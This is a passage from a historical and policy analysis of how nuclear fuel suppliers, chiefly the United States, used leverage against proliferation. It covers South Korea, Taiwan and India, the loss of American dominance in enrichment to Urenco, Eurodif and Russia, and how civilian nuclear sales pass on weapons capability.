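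Park needed plutonium, and therefore a way to reprocess spent fuel. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, trace the search from January 1972, when American opposition blocked approaches to American and Japanese companies. South Korea then turned to France, and in April 1975 it signed a contract with Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a small reprocessing plant. South Korean officials called it a training laboratory, and their ambassador said it was too small to make weapons material. American officials answered that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs, and the ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

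South Korea had just ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. The treaty does not forbid reprocessing, and Japan was buying a much larger plant from France. Seoul resented the difference in treatment and offered to admit American inspectors. Washington refused. An American official explained that it objected to the physical presence of a plutonium plant in South Korea, which inspection would not remove.

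Washington began its campaign by telling Seoul that their existing agreement gave the United States a veto over reprocessing fuel from American reactors, and by August 1975 Seoul had accepted this reading. According to a State Department telegram, members of Congress had pressed the point because an export licence for the first fuel for Kori-1 was still pending. Canada, which was also selling South Korea reactors, obtained a similar veto. The two vetoes would have left the French plant with very little spent fuel that it could lawfully process.

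In late August Ambassador Richard Sneider asked the South Koreans to cancel the plant altogether. They refused on 8 September, and Sneider replied that they were jeopardising the Kori-2 loan and perhaps future American support for their nuclear programme. They refused again on 23 October. Two senior State Department officials then urged Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, in the secret memorandum *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), to make the threat explicit. If South Korea went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for the $249 million, and future co-operation between the two governments could suffer. The two officials suspected "an element of bluff" in the South Korean position and thought Seoul expected Washington to back down. Kissinger approved stronger opposition on 2 December.

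The plan threatened to withhold money and future help, but it explicitly exempted private nuclear trade, the security relationship and existing fuel contracts, which covered Kori-1 and Kori-2. Habib and Lord also acknowledged that other suppliers reduced American leverage. French companies were already discussing reactor sales that could displace later American orders and perhaps Kori-2.

Washington dealt with this by seeking the other suppliers' cooperation. France had said it would accept a cancellation if its company recovered its costs. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum by Lodal and Elliott of Kissinger's National Security Council staff, put those costs at roughly $4 million, less than 2 per cent of the Kori-2 credits. Canada postponed signing the agreement that its reactor sale required. Canadian reactors ran on natural uranium, so they offered South Korea a way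 to rely less on American enrichment. In January 1976 a State Department telegram relayed a South Korean warning of a "very severe reaction" in Park's office if the Canadians failed to sign on the 26th.

South Korea cancelled the French contract that month. Kissinger later agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

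Historians disagree about what decided the matter. Choi and Lee attribute much of the outcome to France. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers, and after progress in those talks he held back approval of the plant. In December 1975 the French company told a South Korean official that the president doubted the project's peaceful purpose. Seoul concluded that it had nothing more to gain from France. If they are right, the United States was by then asking South Korea to give up a plant it probably could not get.

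Other scholars attribute the cancellation to President Ford's assurances that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay. Han (2023), in *The Failed Plan*, objects that they show only that the assurances and the cancellation came at about the same time. Han argues that offers of help with nuclear energy persuaded Seoul. But those offers also coincided with French delay and Canadian pressure, so Han's explanation has much the same problem.

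Park also could not easily separate the reactor loan from the alliance. Lodal and Elliott had complained that the State Department's plan assumed the two were separable. In August 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Park that a South Korean effort to get nuclear weapons was the only thing that could undermine the two countries' political relationship. In December Sneider warned that Seoul was risking its wider partnership with Washington, including on security, a warning that could raise the prospect of a troop withdrawal in Park's mind without an explicit threat.

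In the leverage model, co-operation among the three suppliers mattered more than the size of the American loan. It lengthened R, the time South Korea would need to replace American help. It also lowered V, the value of persisting with the plant, because France was unlikely to deliver it. Neither change removed Park's reason for wanting a bomb. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes a weapons programme that continued after 1975 and an American threat to rupture the alliance over it. Leverage over nuclear supply helped to stop the plant, but stopping the weapons programme also required the threat to the alliance.

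### Taiwan, 1976 to 1978 and 1987 to 1988

Taiwan was building American power reactors, the first of which started up in 1977, and it needed American enriched uranium to run them. It had few other potential suppliers. The United Nations had given China's seat to Beijing in 1971, and most countries that could sell reactors and fuel did not want to anger Beijing by helping Taiwan with a sensitive nuclear project. Taiwan also relied on American arms and a 1954 mutual defence treaty with the United States.

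Taiwan's suspicious work took place at the government's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. The institute had a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada, of the same general type as the one that made the plutonium for India's test. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so Taiwan could fuel it without American enrichment, and it could make roughly enough plutonium for one bomb a year. The institute was also building a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1972 American intelligence agencies had concluded that Taiwan wanted to be able to make and test a nuclear device.

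The United States could not stop this reactor by withholding enriched fuel, so it threatened the power programme instead. In September 1976, after press reports of secret reprocessing, Ambassador Leonard Unger warned Premier Chiang Ching-kuo that such work would put American nuclear co-operation at risk. Chiang's government promised in a diplomatic note that it would neither develop nuclear weapons nor engage in reprocessing. American experts who visited the institute early in 1977 were not satisfied, and the Carter administration made more detailed demands. Taiwan dismantled the reprocessing laboratory, suspended operation of the research reactor and gave up its small stock of separated plutonium. In 1978 Washington raised new suspicions, this time about enrichment research. Chiang repeated the assurances but complained bitterly about how Washington was treating his government.

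The research reactor later restarted, and in the 1980s the institute returned to forbidden work. By 1987 it was building another facility that could separate plutonium. One of the institute's deputy directors, Chang Hsien-yi, had been passing information to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which brought him to the United States in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died the same month. The Reagan administration demanded that his successor, Lee Teng-hui, end the work, and within about two months Taiwan had shut the research reactor for good. The Americans also removed the heavy water the reactor needed to run.

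The American security guarantee changed between the two rounds. Washington broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, and the defence treaty lapsed a year later. Taiwan had also become more dependent on nuclear supply. By the late 1980s, six American-designed reactors produced close to half of its electricity, so a cut-off would have done far more damage than in 1976. These changes make the second round better evidence for the power of nuclear supply than the South Korean case.

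Taiwan's case is still ambiguous evidence. The United States remained Taiwan's main source of arms and the only power likely to defend it, so the end of the treaty may have made Taiwan more anxious to keep American goodwill. But it may also have strengthened the case for a bomb, since Taiwan could rely less on American help. Chiang's death mattered too, because Lee had less reason to defend a secret programme he had not started.

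Detection was important in both rounds. The United States had inspectors, visiting experts and finally an informant inside the institute, which raised p, the chance of a cut-off. A programme like Taiwan's was most valuable if it stayed secret until the weapon was ready, because discovery could bring a cut-off, or even a Chinese attack, while Taiwan still had no bomb. L was also large and R was long. Yet by 1987 Taiwan had broken the promise it made in 1976, which suggests that a supplier with this kind of leverage has to keep checking and be willing to repeat the threat.

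### India and the Tarapur fuel, 1974 to 1982

India's dependence was much narrower. The American company General Electric had built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, which had supplied electricity since 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply the reactors' enriched uranium for 30 years and India was to use no other. India had no enrichment plant that could replace this supply. But Tarapur's 420 megawatts was less than 2 per cent of the country's generating capacity in 1980, and the other reactors India was building ran on natural uranium. A shutdown would have hurt the industrial region around Bombay without seriously damaging the national economy.

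In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor, so the Tarapur fuel had no direct part in the test. Canada ended its nuclear co-operation with India. The United States asked India for an assurance that it would not use the Tarapur material in any explosive, received one, and kept shipping fuel.

The serious threat came with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which set a two-year deadline for accepting safeguards on all nuclear activities. India already accepted safeguards at Tarapur but refused to extend them to the rest of its program. Indian officials argued that the 1963 agreement bound the United States until 1993 and that Congress could not change it unilaterally. They also objected to the NPT, which let five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. Safeguards on all its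 activities would have closed India's route to a weapon, and India valued that route far more than the output of two power stations.

The American government then disagreed over whether to carry out its threat. In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such exports, split evenly on a shipment, and President Carter authorised it. In May 1980, after the two years had run out, the commission unanimously rejected licences for roughly 40 tonnes of fuel. Carter again authorised the export. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and he did not want a quarrel with India. His administration also argued that India had applied before the new requirement took effect. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the export, but the Senate upheld Carter's decision by 48 votes to 46, and fuel went to India that autumn.

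A supplier that has twice waived its conditions can still enforce them the third time, but the buyer has good reason to doubt that it will. In India's case, the fuel also gave the buyer more time. Neff and Jacoby (1979), in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study for the US Department of Energy, point out that each yearly reload takes more than 20 months to make, so a good deal of uranium is always in production. They estimated that this "flywheel effect" would let most countries with large nuclear programmes run their reactors for three to six years after a complete loss of uranium supply, and for up to several years after a loss of enrichment. Countries with small programmes had somewhat less time. India made its own fuel assemblies from imported enriched uranium, so each delivery before a cut-off raised S, the number of months it could hold out.

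India could also make a threat of its own, because spent fuel containing plutonium was accumulating at Tarapur. Indian officials said that if the United States broke the 1963 agreement, India would be free of its obligations too, including the safeguards and the limits on reprocessing. A cut-off could therefore have ended the restrictions on the material that the United States most wanted to control. It would also have given India a reason to reprocess the spent fuel, since Indian scientists were studying a substitute fuel that mixed plutonium with natural uranium.

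In July 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed to let France take over supplying fuel to Tarapur. France did not then require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities, and in November it concluded a supply agreement that kept Tarapur itself under safeguards. The arrangement let the United States avoid both breaking its own law and openly breaking its contract. French deliveries continued into the early 1990s, and India never accepted the 1978 Act's condition.

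The threat to India was therefore weak on nearly every term of the model. L was modest for the country as a whole, and V was very high. Carter's waivers reduced p, and France shortened R before India's stocks ran out. Cold War politics explains the 1980 shipment at least as well as any weakness in the fuel trade does. A president less worried about Afghanistan might have let the cut-off happen. Even then, India would probably have found another supplier, made a substitute or closed Tarapur before it gave up its weapons option.

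India did not test again until 1998, but American pressure may not have been the reason. India had already shown that it could build a device, and its leaders had other reasons to wait, including cost and the danger of provoking Pakistan. American policy did preserve safeguards on the Tarapur fuel, but it did so by helping India find a new supplier rather than by leaving it without fuel.

### Miller's study and the programmes that never began

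South Korea, Taiwan and India had all started weapons-related work before the United States seriously threatened them. Governments that considered the likely consequences and never started leave much less evidence. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that these governments account for most of the sanctions policy's successes.

The argument concerns laws that Congress passed from 1976 onwards. These laws threatened to end economic and military aid to countries that acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology on unacceptable terms, and the 1978 Act threatened to end nuclear exports. Once leaders believed these threats, those who depended on the United States had good reason not to start a nuclear weapons program. Leaders who depended on it less, or who cared little about trade and aid, went ahead. The United States then imposed sanctions mainly on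 governments that had already decided they could bear them, so the sanctions usually failed. Social scientists call this a selection effect, because the visible cases are not typical of all the governments the policy influenced.

Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed can make the policy look less effective than it is. Suppose that 20 governments want a bomb and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. A credible threat stops 14 of the 15 from starting a programme. The fifteenth underestimates the threat, starts one, and gives it up after sanctions. The five independent governments start programmes and continue them under sanctions. Sanctions therefore succeed in one of six cases, but the policy has prevented or ended 15 of 20 programmes.

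Miller tests the argument with a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American non-proliferation sanctions, and a close study of South Korea and Taiwan. The statistical analysis examines whether dependence on the United States for trade and security made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. After the late 1970s, only isolated and inward-looking governments pursued the bomb and suffered sanctions for it, and those sanctions did not stop programmes already under way. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun since.

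Nobody can observe a programme that a threat prevented, and leaders rarely announce that they considered nuclear weapons but gave up the idea for fear of losing American aid. In the invented example, if the 14 governments had never wanted a bomb, the record would still be one success in six, and the policy would deserve credit for only one case.

Miller replies by testing whether the threat or a general loss of interest better explains the decline. If governments everywhere had lost interest, the decline should have appeared among independent countries too. If the threat caused it, dependent countries should have become less likely to start weapons programs, and only after the threat became credible. Miller (2014) reports this second pattern in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, and attributes most of the decline in proliferation over time to deterrence.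 South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions that the theory can explain. Both depended heavily on the United States but began before the new laws, when they could more easily underestimate the American reaction, and both stopped when the threat became clear. India had less to lose and kept its weapons option.

The argument has persuaded many specialists, including Julia MacDonald, who reviewed Miller's later book in an ISSF roundtable and found its emphasis on American sanctions from the mid-1970s convincing. The comparison between dependent and independent countries answers the simplest objection, but other things changed in the same years. The main nuclear exporters agreed to restrain sales of reprocessing and enrichment plants, and many more countries joined the NPT. Both changes may have most affected countries with close Western ties, which are largely the ones that depended on the United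 States. The numbers are also small enough, with new programmes falling from about a dozen to a couple, that a few decisions made for local reasons can shift the result.

The more important limit for a seller of technology is that Miller's definition of dependence covers all of a country's economic and security ties with the United States, and fuel is only a small part of those. The finding is good evidence that a superpower can deter clients who need its market, aid and protection. It is much weaker evidence of what a supplier can achieve when its only threat is to stop selling one product. Of the three cases here, Tarapur comes closest to that situation.

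## How the United States lost its hold on nuclear fuel supply

France was able to take over supplying fuel to Tarapur in 1982 because it had a large enrichment plant with spare capacity. A decade earlier, only the United States sold enrichment to other countries on a large scale. It lost that position partly because its customers had long wanted an alternative and partly because of its own decisions.

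### Pierrelatte

The joint European plant was largely a French idea. From 1955 France pressed for it among the countries that were about to found Euratom, the European nuclear community, and by the end of 1957 it was campaigning to start at once. But power companies that could buy cheap American fuel had little reason to help pay for a plant.

France also wanted highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 1957, according to SIPRI, the French, West German and Italian defence ministers secretly agreed that West Germany and Italy would give money and technical help for an enrichment plant in France. Charles de Gaulle rejected the agreement after he came to power in 1958, because he did not want to bring West Germany closer to nuclear arms. In 1960 France began building alone at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley. The United States strongly opposed the project and hinted several times that France might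 eventually get American uranium-235 for its weapons instead. The plant started up between 1964 and 1967 and made the highly enriched uranium for the trigger of France's first hydrogen bomb, exploded in 1968.

Cheap American fuel had discouraged governments that mainly wanted electricity from enriching their own uranium, but it did not meet the needs of a government that also wanted a bomb. France built an enrichment plant at Pierrelatte for its weapons program, which left it with engineers who could build a much larger civil plant.

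### Urenco, Eurodif and Soviet enrichment

By the late 1960s other European governments had commercial reasons to enrich uranium. French and German companies were preparing to sell reactors in competition with Westinghouse and General Electric, but their customers would depend on the US government for fuel. Neff and Jacoby think the French and German governments very likely saw this as a disadvantage.

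West Germany and Italy proposed a common European plant in 1966, but neither Britain nor France would give West Germany access to its diffusion technology. Britain offered a purely commercial share in an enlarged British plant, but West Germany declined. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each developed a centrifuge, which gave them another way to work together. They announced their co-operation in 1968 and founded Urenco by treaty in 1970. Each government can veto sensitive decisions, including the transfer of technology to other countries. Urenco made its first commercial deliveries in 1976.

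Eurodif began as a French-led study group on a large diffusion plant. France needed partners to share the cost and guarantee sales, because a diffusion plant must be very large to be economic. The Urenco countries left the group in May 1973, and the remaining members formed a company that year. In 1974 they decided to build at Tricastin, near Pierrelatte.

Sweden then withdrew, probably because it was unsure how many reactors it would build. Contracts with the United States and the Soviet Union already covered its existing needs. Sweden's 10 per cent share went to Iran, which held it through Sofidif, a joint company with France. By the early 1980s France owned just over half of Eurodif, Italy 17.5 per cent, and Belgium and Spain 11.1 per cent each. Iran got no fuel after its revolution, which showed that even a shareholder could not count on supply once it had quarrelled with the country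 where the plant stood.

The Soviet Union offered a faster alternative because it already had the plants. From 1970, European utilities signed contracts with Techsnabexport, the Soviet export agency, for deliveries between 1974 and 1990. West Germany bought the most. France made its own purchase in 1971 without going through Euratom. The European Court of Justice ruled against the purchase, but the ruling had little effect. GAO reported that the Soviet Union set its prices slightly below American prices and offered terms customers considered more flexible.

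The United States responded in 1971 by proposing a multinational plant that would use American technology. Its conditions protected American sales of components and kept every market open to American enrichment. European governments suspected that the United States was using security as a pretext for protecting its commercial interests, and it eventually dropped the proposal after disagreements among its officials.

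### The closing of the order book in 1974

Until 1973 a customer could order American enrichment about a year before it needed the first delivery and then take only what its reactor used. In September 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission began requiring customers to sign eight years ahead, make fixed commitments for about ten years of fuel, and pay heavily if they withdrew. The commission wanted to plan its production, and it hoped that private companies would build the next plants, each of which would take about eight years. During the transition, customers who needed a first delivery between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

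The commission's Brussels office reported in March 1974 that Europeans had little interest in the new contracts and were waiting for Urenco and Eurodif. At the end of May the office expected requests for only seven reactors, but by the deadline western Europe had submitted requests for 33. GAO could not fully explain the rush but pointed to several likely causes. The oil crisis had led France to expand its reactor programme beyond what its share of Eurodif could fuel, and Urenco was running late. European utilities seem to have wanted American fuel until their own enrichment plants were ready.

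The contracts themselves also created demand. Montange (1986), in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*, points out that fuel is cheap compared with a reactor, which is useless without it. Utilities that feared a shortage therefore ordered fuel for every reactor they might build. (Montange, a lawyer, had advised companies in the uranium industry, which suffered from the glut that followed.)

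GAO measured demand on the American plants by the capacity, in megawatts, of the power stations they would have to fuel. On 30 June 1974 the commission had contracts for 273,000 megawatts and requests for another 91,000, of which 75,000 were foreign. Its three plants could fuel about 290,000 megawatts as then operated, or 320,000 if they used more natural uranium for each unit of fuel. Contracts and requests together exceeded even the higher figure by 44,000 megawatts.

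The commission had already suspended new long-term contracts on 9 June. In August it approved firm contracts for all 15 American applications and 33 of the 78 foreign ones. It offered conditional contracts for the other 45, which would take effect only if American regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. Using plutonium would have freed enough enrichment to cover the shortfall. On 6 August President Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers even without that approval, and three days later he left office. Officials repeated the promise, but a new plant would cost about $3 billion and no company had committed to building one.

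The commission also damaged confidence by the way it divided the firm contracts. It had always served customers in order of application, on the grounds that favouring some would undermine its assurances to all. Strict order would have given western Europe one firm contract for its 33 requests and Japan 25 for its 27. The commission moved five from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain, and a sixth to Puerto Rico. During the suspension it also signed provisional contracts for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran, because Nixon had promised those countries fuel. Each exception had diplomatic reasons, but other customers could see that politics affected their place in the queue.

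Foreign customers signed 27 of the conditional contracts. Neff and Jacoby record that 25 of these later ended, some because the customer had taken over someone else's firm contract, and that two South Korean customers converted theirs to firm ones. They also report that some abroad suspected Washington of trying to sell more American reactors or to tie up customers before the European plants could compete. Neff and Jacoby disagree and blame the attempt to bring in private industry, but a customer could decide whether to pay for a second source without knowing which explanation was right.

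GAO warned that as other countries found new sources of nuclear fuel, the United States could lose the leverage of a dominant supplier, including its influence over the spread of nuclear weapons. It thought that ending long-term contracts without a firm plan for new plants might have encouraged those countries to look elsewhere. The United States accepted no new orders for four years.

The shortage never came. In 1973 the commission expected the United States alone to have 1,200,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but the country had less than 100,000 that year. By the start of the 1980s the American enrichment plants were running at about 40 per cent of capacity, according to GAO.

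### West Germany's sale to Brazil

The United States still refused to export enrichment or reprocessing plants, and some customers now wanted both. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil almost the whole nuclear fuel cycle. The contract covered up to eight power reactors, an enrichment plant, a fuel factory and a pilot reprocessing plant, and it gave Germany some rights to exploit Brazilian uranium. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It accepted stricter safeguards than the IAEA normally required, but critics doubted that the safeguards would last once Brazil had the plants.

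Washington pressed West Germany to cancel its contract with Brazil and then pressed Brazil, without success. In 1977 West Germany agreed to stop exporting reprocessing plants but exempted the Brazilian contract. American pressure did work on South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) concluded that American policies, including restrictions on exporting enrichment technology, had contributed to American companies losing reactor orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977.

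The sale achieved much less than either government planned. Only one of the eight reactors has started up, in 2000. Brazil gave up the German enrichment process, which forced gas through curved nozzles, because it used too much electricity. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges in a separate programme that the German safeguards did not cover. The sale immediately weakened the American bargaining position, because a customer refused by the United States could now go to another Western supplier.

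Several suppliers could still impose conditions on their sales if they agreed on them. GAO had concluded in 1976 that dominance in nuclear sales gave the United States the best opportunity to promote non-proliferation, but that the growing number of suppliers made joint controls essential. Agreement was difficult even inside Urenco. When it arranged to supply Brazil with low-enriched uranium, the Dutch parliament demanded tighter rules on storing the resulting plutonium, while Britain and West Germany were less willing to insist on them.

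### The dispute over the 1978 Act

Critics thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made the United States an unreliable supplier because it changed the terms for existing customers. Neff and Jacoby distinguish the price of fuel from its "sovereign" cost, meaning the political concessions a supplier demands. A contract that shares the risk of rising prices still cannot protect a buyer if a foreign legislature changes the law.

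Customers had been uneasy for several years. When American regulators began to examine export licences more closely in 1975, West Germany's research minister called the resulting delays an export ban and said they showed the need for independence. Canada also wanted new terms, and in 1977 it stopped uranium shipments to Japan and the Euratom countries until they negotiated them. Spain and Yugoslavia then took the American demand to renegotiate as another sign that the United States was an unreliable supplier. Neff and Jacoby thought the Act gave the least assurance to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though secure fuel might do the most to discourage national enrichment plants in those countries.

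Defenders of the Act could reply that India's test had shown the old terms to be too weak, and that a promise of reliable fuel would not have strengthened them. Influence over a customer had little value if the supplier could not use it to obtain safeguards. The Act's most disputed safeguards condition added little for most customers, because they had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had already accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities.

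The evidence on lost trade favours the Act's defenders. GAO's 1980 study found little evidence that the Act itself had cost American companies export sales, although customers complained about the restrictions and delays. GAO could not measure the Act's full effect, and orders for new reactors were already scarce. A year later, GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* called the Act an important step but reported limited results and a considerable negative reaction abroad. The Act did not cause the creation of Urenco or Eurodif, since when it passed Urenco was already delivering fuel and Eurodif's plant was almost finished.

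In 1992 the main nuclear exporters, including France and Germany, adopted the Act's central condition, which required safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities. This supports the defenders' view that suppliers could demand strong terms. But the agreement came 14 years after the Act and followed the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. The critics' objection to changing the terms for existing customers still stands, because those customers had invested based on the earlier promise.

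### American conduct and the wish for independence

According to *Uranium Enrichment*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983), the American plants met between 70 and 100 per cent of non-communist demand from 1969 to 1979 and an estimated 60 per cent in 1983. Bodde (1985), testifying to Congress for the same office, put the share at 47 per cent. The table shows these figures alongside the price of a separative work unit, with the 1989 price taken from GAO.

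| Year | American market share | American price | European price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | about 90% | the lower | the higher |
| 1983 | 60% | $140 | $100–120 (all foreign suppliers) |
| 1985 | 47% | $135 | about $90 from Urenco, $115 from Eurodif |
| 1989 | – | $117 | $178–193 for the owners' own utilities, under $117 for new customers |

The first and last rows are strong evidence that buyers wanted independence. In 1979 Urenco and Eurodif charged significantly more than the United States, and ten years later their partners were still paying at least 50% more than the American price. The partners had built the plants to control their energy supply and support their own industries, as Bodde also concluded, and they accepted the extra cost, so cheaper American fuel would probably not have won them back.

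The order of events supports this. Pierrelatte, the Soviet contracts, Urenco and the formation of Eurodif all came before the order book closed. By 1984 American officials counted 20 enrichment contracts lost since 1979, worth more than $5 billion. Montange notes that 18 of them involved West German, Spanish, Swedish or Swiss interests. The West German business went to Urenco, in which West Germany had a share, and much of the Spanish business went to Eurodif, in which Spain had a share.

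American conduct explains more about the speed of the decline and about customers who owned no plant. The 1974 decisions made a large plant look safer than it was, just as the Eurodif partners were deciding how much to invest. Italy's original quarter share could have fuelled 23,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, but Italy was expected to have at most 4,000 by the mid-1980s. Once such plants existed, their owners had to cut prices to sell the surplus. Sweden's departure from Eurodif suggests that some countries would have felt less need to invest if their existing contracts had seemed secure.

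The United States also became an expensive producer. It had signed electricity contracts based on its mistaken forecasts and expected to pay about $1.2 billion for power it did not use. It spent $2.7 billion on a centrifuge plant in Ohio that it abandoned in 1985. A senior Energy Department official admitted that "we have acted as though we are monopolists when we are not".

On this evidence, the United States would have lost its near-monopoly even if it had behaved impeccably, because countries with large reactor programmes were willing to pay to end it. Better conduct might have delayed the loss by some years and kept more of the smaller customers. Keeping them would have helped preserve American leverage, since they were the least able to build their own plants and so the most exposed to a cut-off.

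### Russia's position and American dependence

Urenco and Eurodif belonged mostly to American allies, who could be persuaded to apply similar conditions. The United States lost more control through Russia's rise as a supplier. GAO found that American imports of Soviet uranium in 1991 were about 17 times as large as in 1986 and equalled 17 per cent of the country's nuclear fuel needs. In 1993 Washington agreed to buy low-enriched uranium that Russia would make by diluting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons. The deal lasted until 2013 and at times supplied about half the fuel for American reactors. It succeeded as disarmament but weakened the case for building American plants. The government sold its enrichment business in 1998, and the last of the old diffusion plants closed in 2013.

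Russia now has a little over 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity. Its state company Rosatom leads the export market for reactors, with about 20 under construction abroad in 2025, in countries including Egypt, Turkey, India and Bangladesh. It often provides finance as well as fuel. In Egypt, a Russian loan of $25 billion covers most of the cost of four reactors. A buyer may therefore owe Russia money for decades and also need its fuel and engineers.

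Russia supplied about 27 per cent of the enrichment that American power companies bought in 2023 and about 20 per cent in 2024. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in May 2024, more than two years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but allowed waivers until the end of 2027. Russia announced its own restrictions on exports to the United States that November but still licensed some shipments. Neither government wanted to end the trade immediately, because the power companies needed time to find other suppliers and Rosatom wanted the income.

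In 2025 the only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States belonged to Urenco. In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion to three companies, including France's Orano, to expand domestic enrichment. Most of the new capacity is due around 2030 or later, after the last waivers expire, so American power companies will have to cover the gap with stocks and European supplies. In the leverage formula, the United States is now a buyer trying to shorten R, the time it needs to replace a supplier, and increase S, its months of stock.

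### Ukraine's change to Westinghouse fuel

Ukraine has gone further than the United States in replacing Russian supply. All 15 of its power reactors are Soviet-designed, and Russia once supplied all their fuel. Replacing that fuel was harder than finding another source of enriched uranium, because the new assemblies had to work safely beside Russian ones.

Westinghouse began a programme to qualify its fuel for Ukrainian reactors in 2000, with American government support, and its first test assemblies entered a reactor there in 2005. Inspectors found damaged assemblies in 2012, and Ukraine stopped loading the fuel until Westinghouse had strengthened the design. Ukraine bought more of it after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, about six of Ukraine's reactors were using Westinghouse fuel. Ukraine then stopped buying fuel from Russia altogether.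 Its two smaller reactors, at Rivne, needed a different assembly, and the first received Westinghouse fuel in September 2023. The Canadian company Cameco supplies the uranium and Urenco enriches it, both under contracts that run to 2035.

The first replacement took more than a decade but was largely complete before Ukraine needed it most. If Ukraine had started in 2022, Russia could have threatened to shut down a large part of Ukraine's electricity supply. Russia had tolerated the early tests and kept selling fuel, perhaps because it expected the tests to fail or because the sales were still profitable.

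Other countries with Soviet-designed reactors have benefited from this work. Bulgaria loaded its first Westinghouse fuel in 2024. In November 2025 Hungary, which had remained much closer to Moscow, agreed to buy about $114 million of Westinghouse fuel. Hungary is also continuing with two new Russian reactors, so it now depends less on Russia for fuel but has begun to depend on it for construction.

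### South Korea's pursuit of enrichment

South Korea gave up a reprocessing plant in 1976 under pressure from its suppliers. It now operates 26 power reactors and sells reactors abroad, but it still imports all its enriched uranium. President Lee Jae-myung said in December 2025 that about 30 per cent came from Russia. In a joint statement in November 2025, Washington dropped its opposition to South Korean enrichment and backed a process leading to civil reprocessing. The statement did not specify when or where either would happen, and it left American legal requirements in place.

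The United States has less to offer in return for restraint than it had in the 1970s. It could then promise South Korea enriched uranium from its own plants, but it now has to import much of what American reactors use. South Korea's request also has non-commercial motives. Some politicians want the country to be able to build a nuclear weapon if American protection fails, and the same joint statement supported South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines, which need enriched fuel. A better American fuel supply would answer the commercial argument for enrichment but would not address these other motives.

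Shared ownership could meet part of the commercial need. Lee said President Trump had suggested an equal partnership in enrichment. In August 2025 two South Korean companies, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power and POSCO International, agreed to explore investing in a plant that the American company Centrus is expanding in Ohio. Such an investment would give South Korea a stake in its own supply while the centrifuges stayed in the United States. But Iran's experience with Eurodif shows that a foreign shareholding may be worth little in a political crisis.

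## Whether civilian nuclear sales helped buyers towards weapons

From the start, Atoms for Peace risked helping customers build nuclear weapons, because civil and military nuclear work use much of the same material, machinery and skill. A supplier whose sales help a customer build a bomb would have done better to refuse, whereas one that loses its customers to a rival loses leverage but is otherwise no worse off than if it had never sold them anything.

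### How a civilian sale passes on capability

Civilian nuclear sales can help a buyer towards weapons most directly through material, such as the plutonium in spent fuel. The buyer may also receive heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Equipment can matter more over time, because a reactor or centrifuge keeps working for years after delivery.

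People trained in civilian nuclear work can later take their skills to military projects. American institutions trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers between the mid-1950s and 1974. But the most damaging leak of knowledge through people came from an industry employee, not a customer's trainee. A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the early 1970s and left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuge designs.

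Engineers also learn things from running a plant that they cannot write down. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, gives the example of centrifuges, whose cylinders spin at about 300 metres a second and crash if inexperienced operators lose control of them. Iraq tried several enrichment methods without success between 1981 and 1991 before settling on one that used electromagnets. Pakistan had an easier time when China gave it enrichment technology in the early 1980s, and Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

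A supplier can count material and sometimes get it back, and inspectors can watch equipment. Nobody can recall what an engineer has learned.

Governments usually distinguish only between sensitive and non-sensitive assistance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), American officials use "sensitive nuclear technology" to mean enrichment and the separation of plutonium, so the sale of a power station does not count. Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance is nearly the same, but adds bomb designs and large quantities of weapons-grade material. Kroenig concedes that the distinction is often fuzzy in practice. By this definition, Canada gave India non-sensitive help and the Soviet Union gave China sensitive help, yet India and China both used what they received to make a bomb.

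### India's CIRUS reactor

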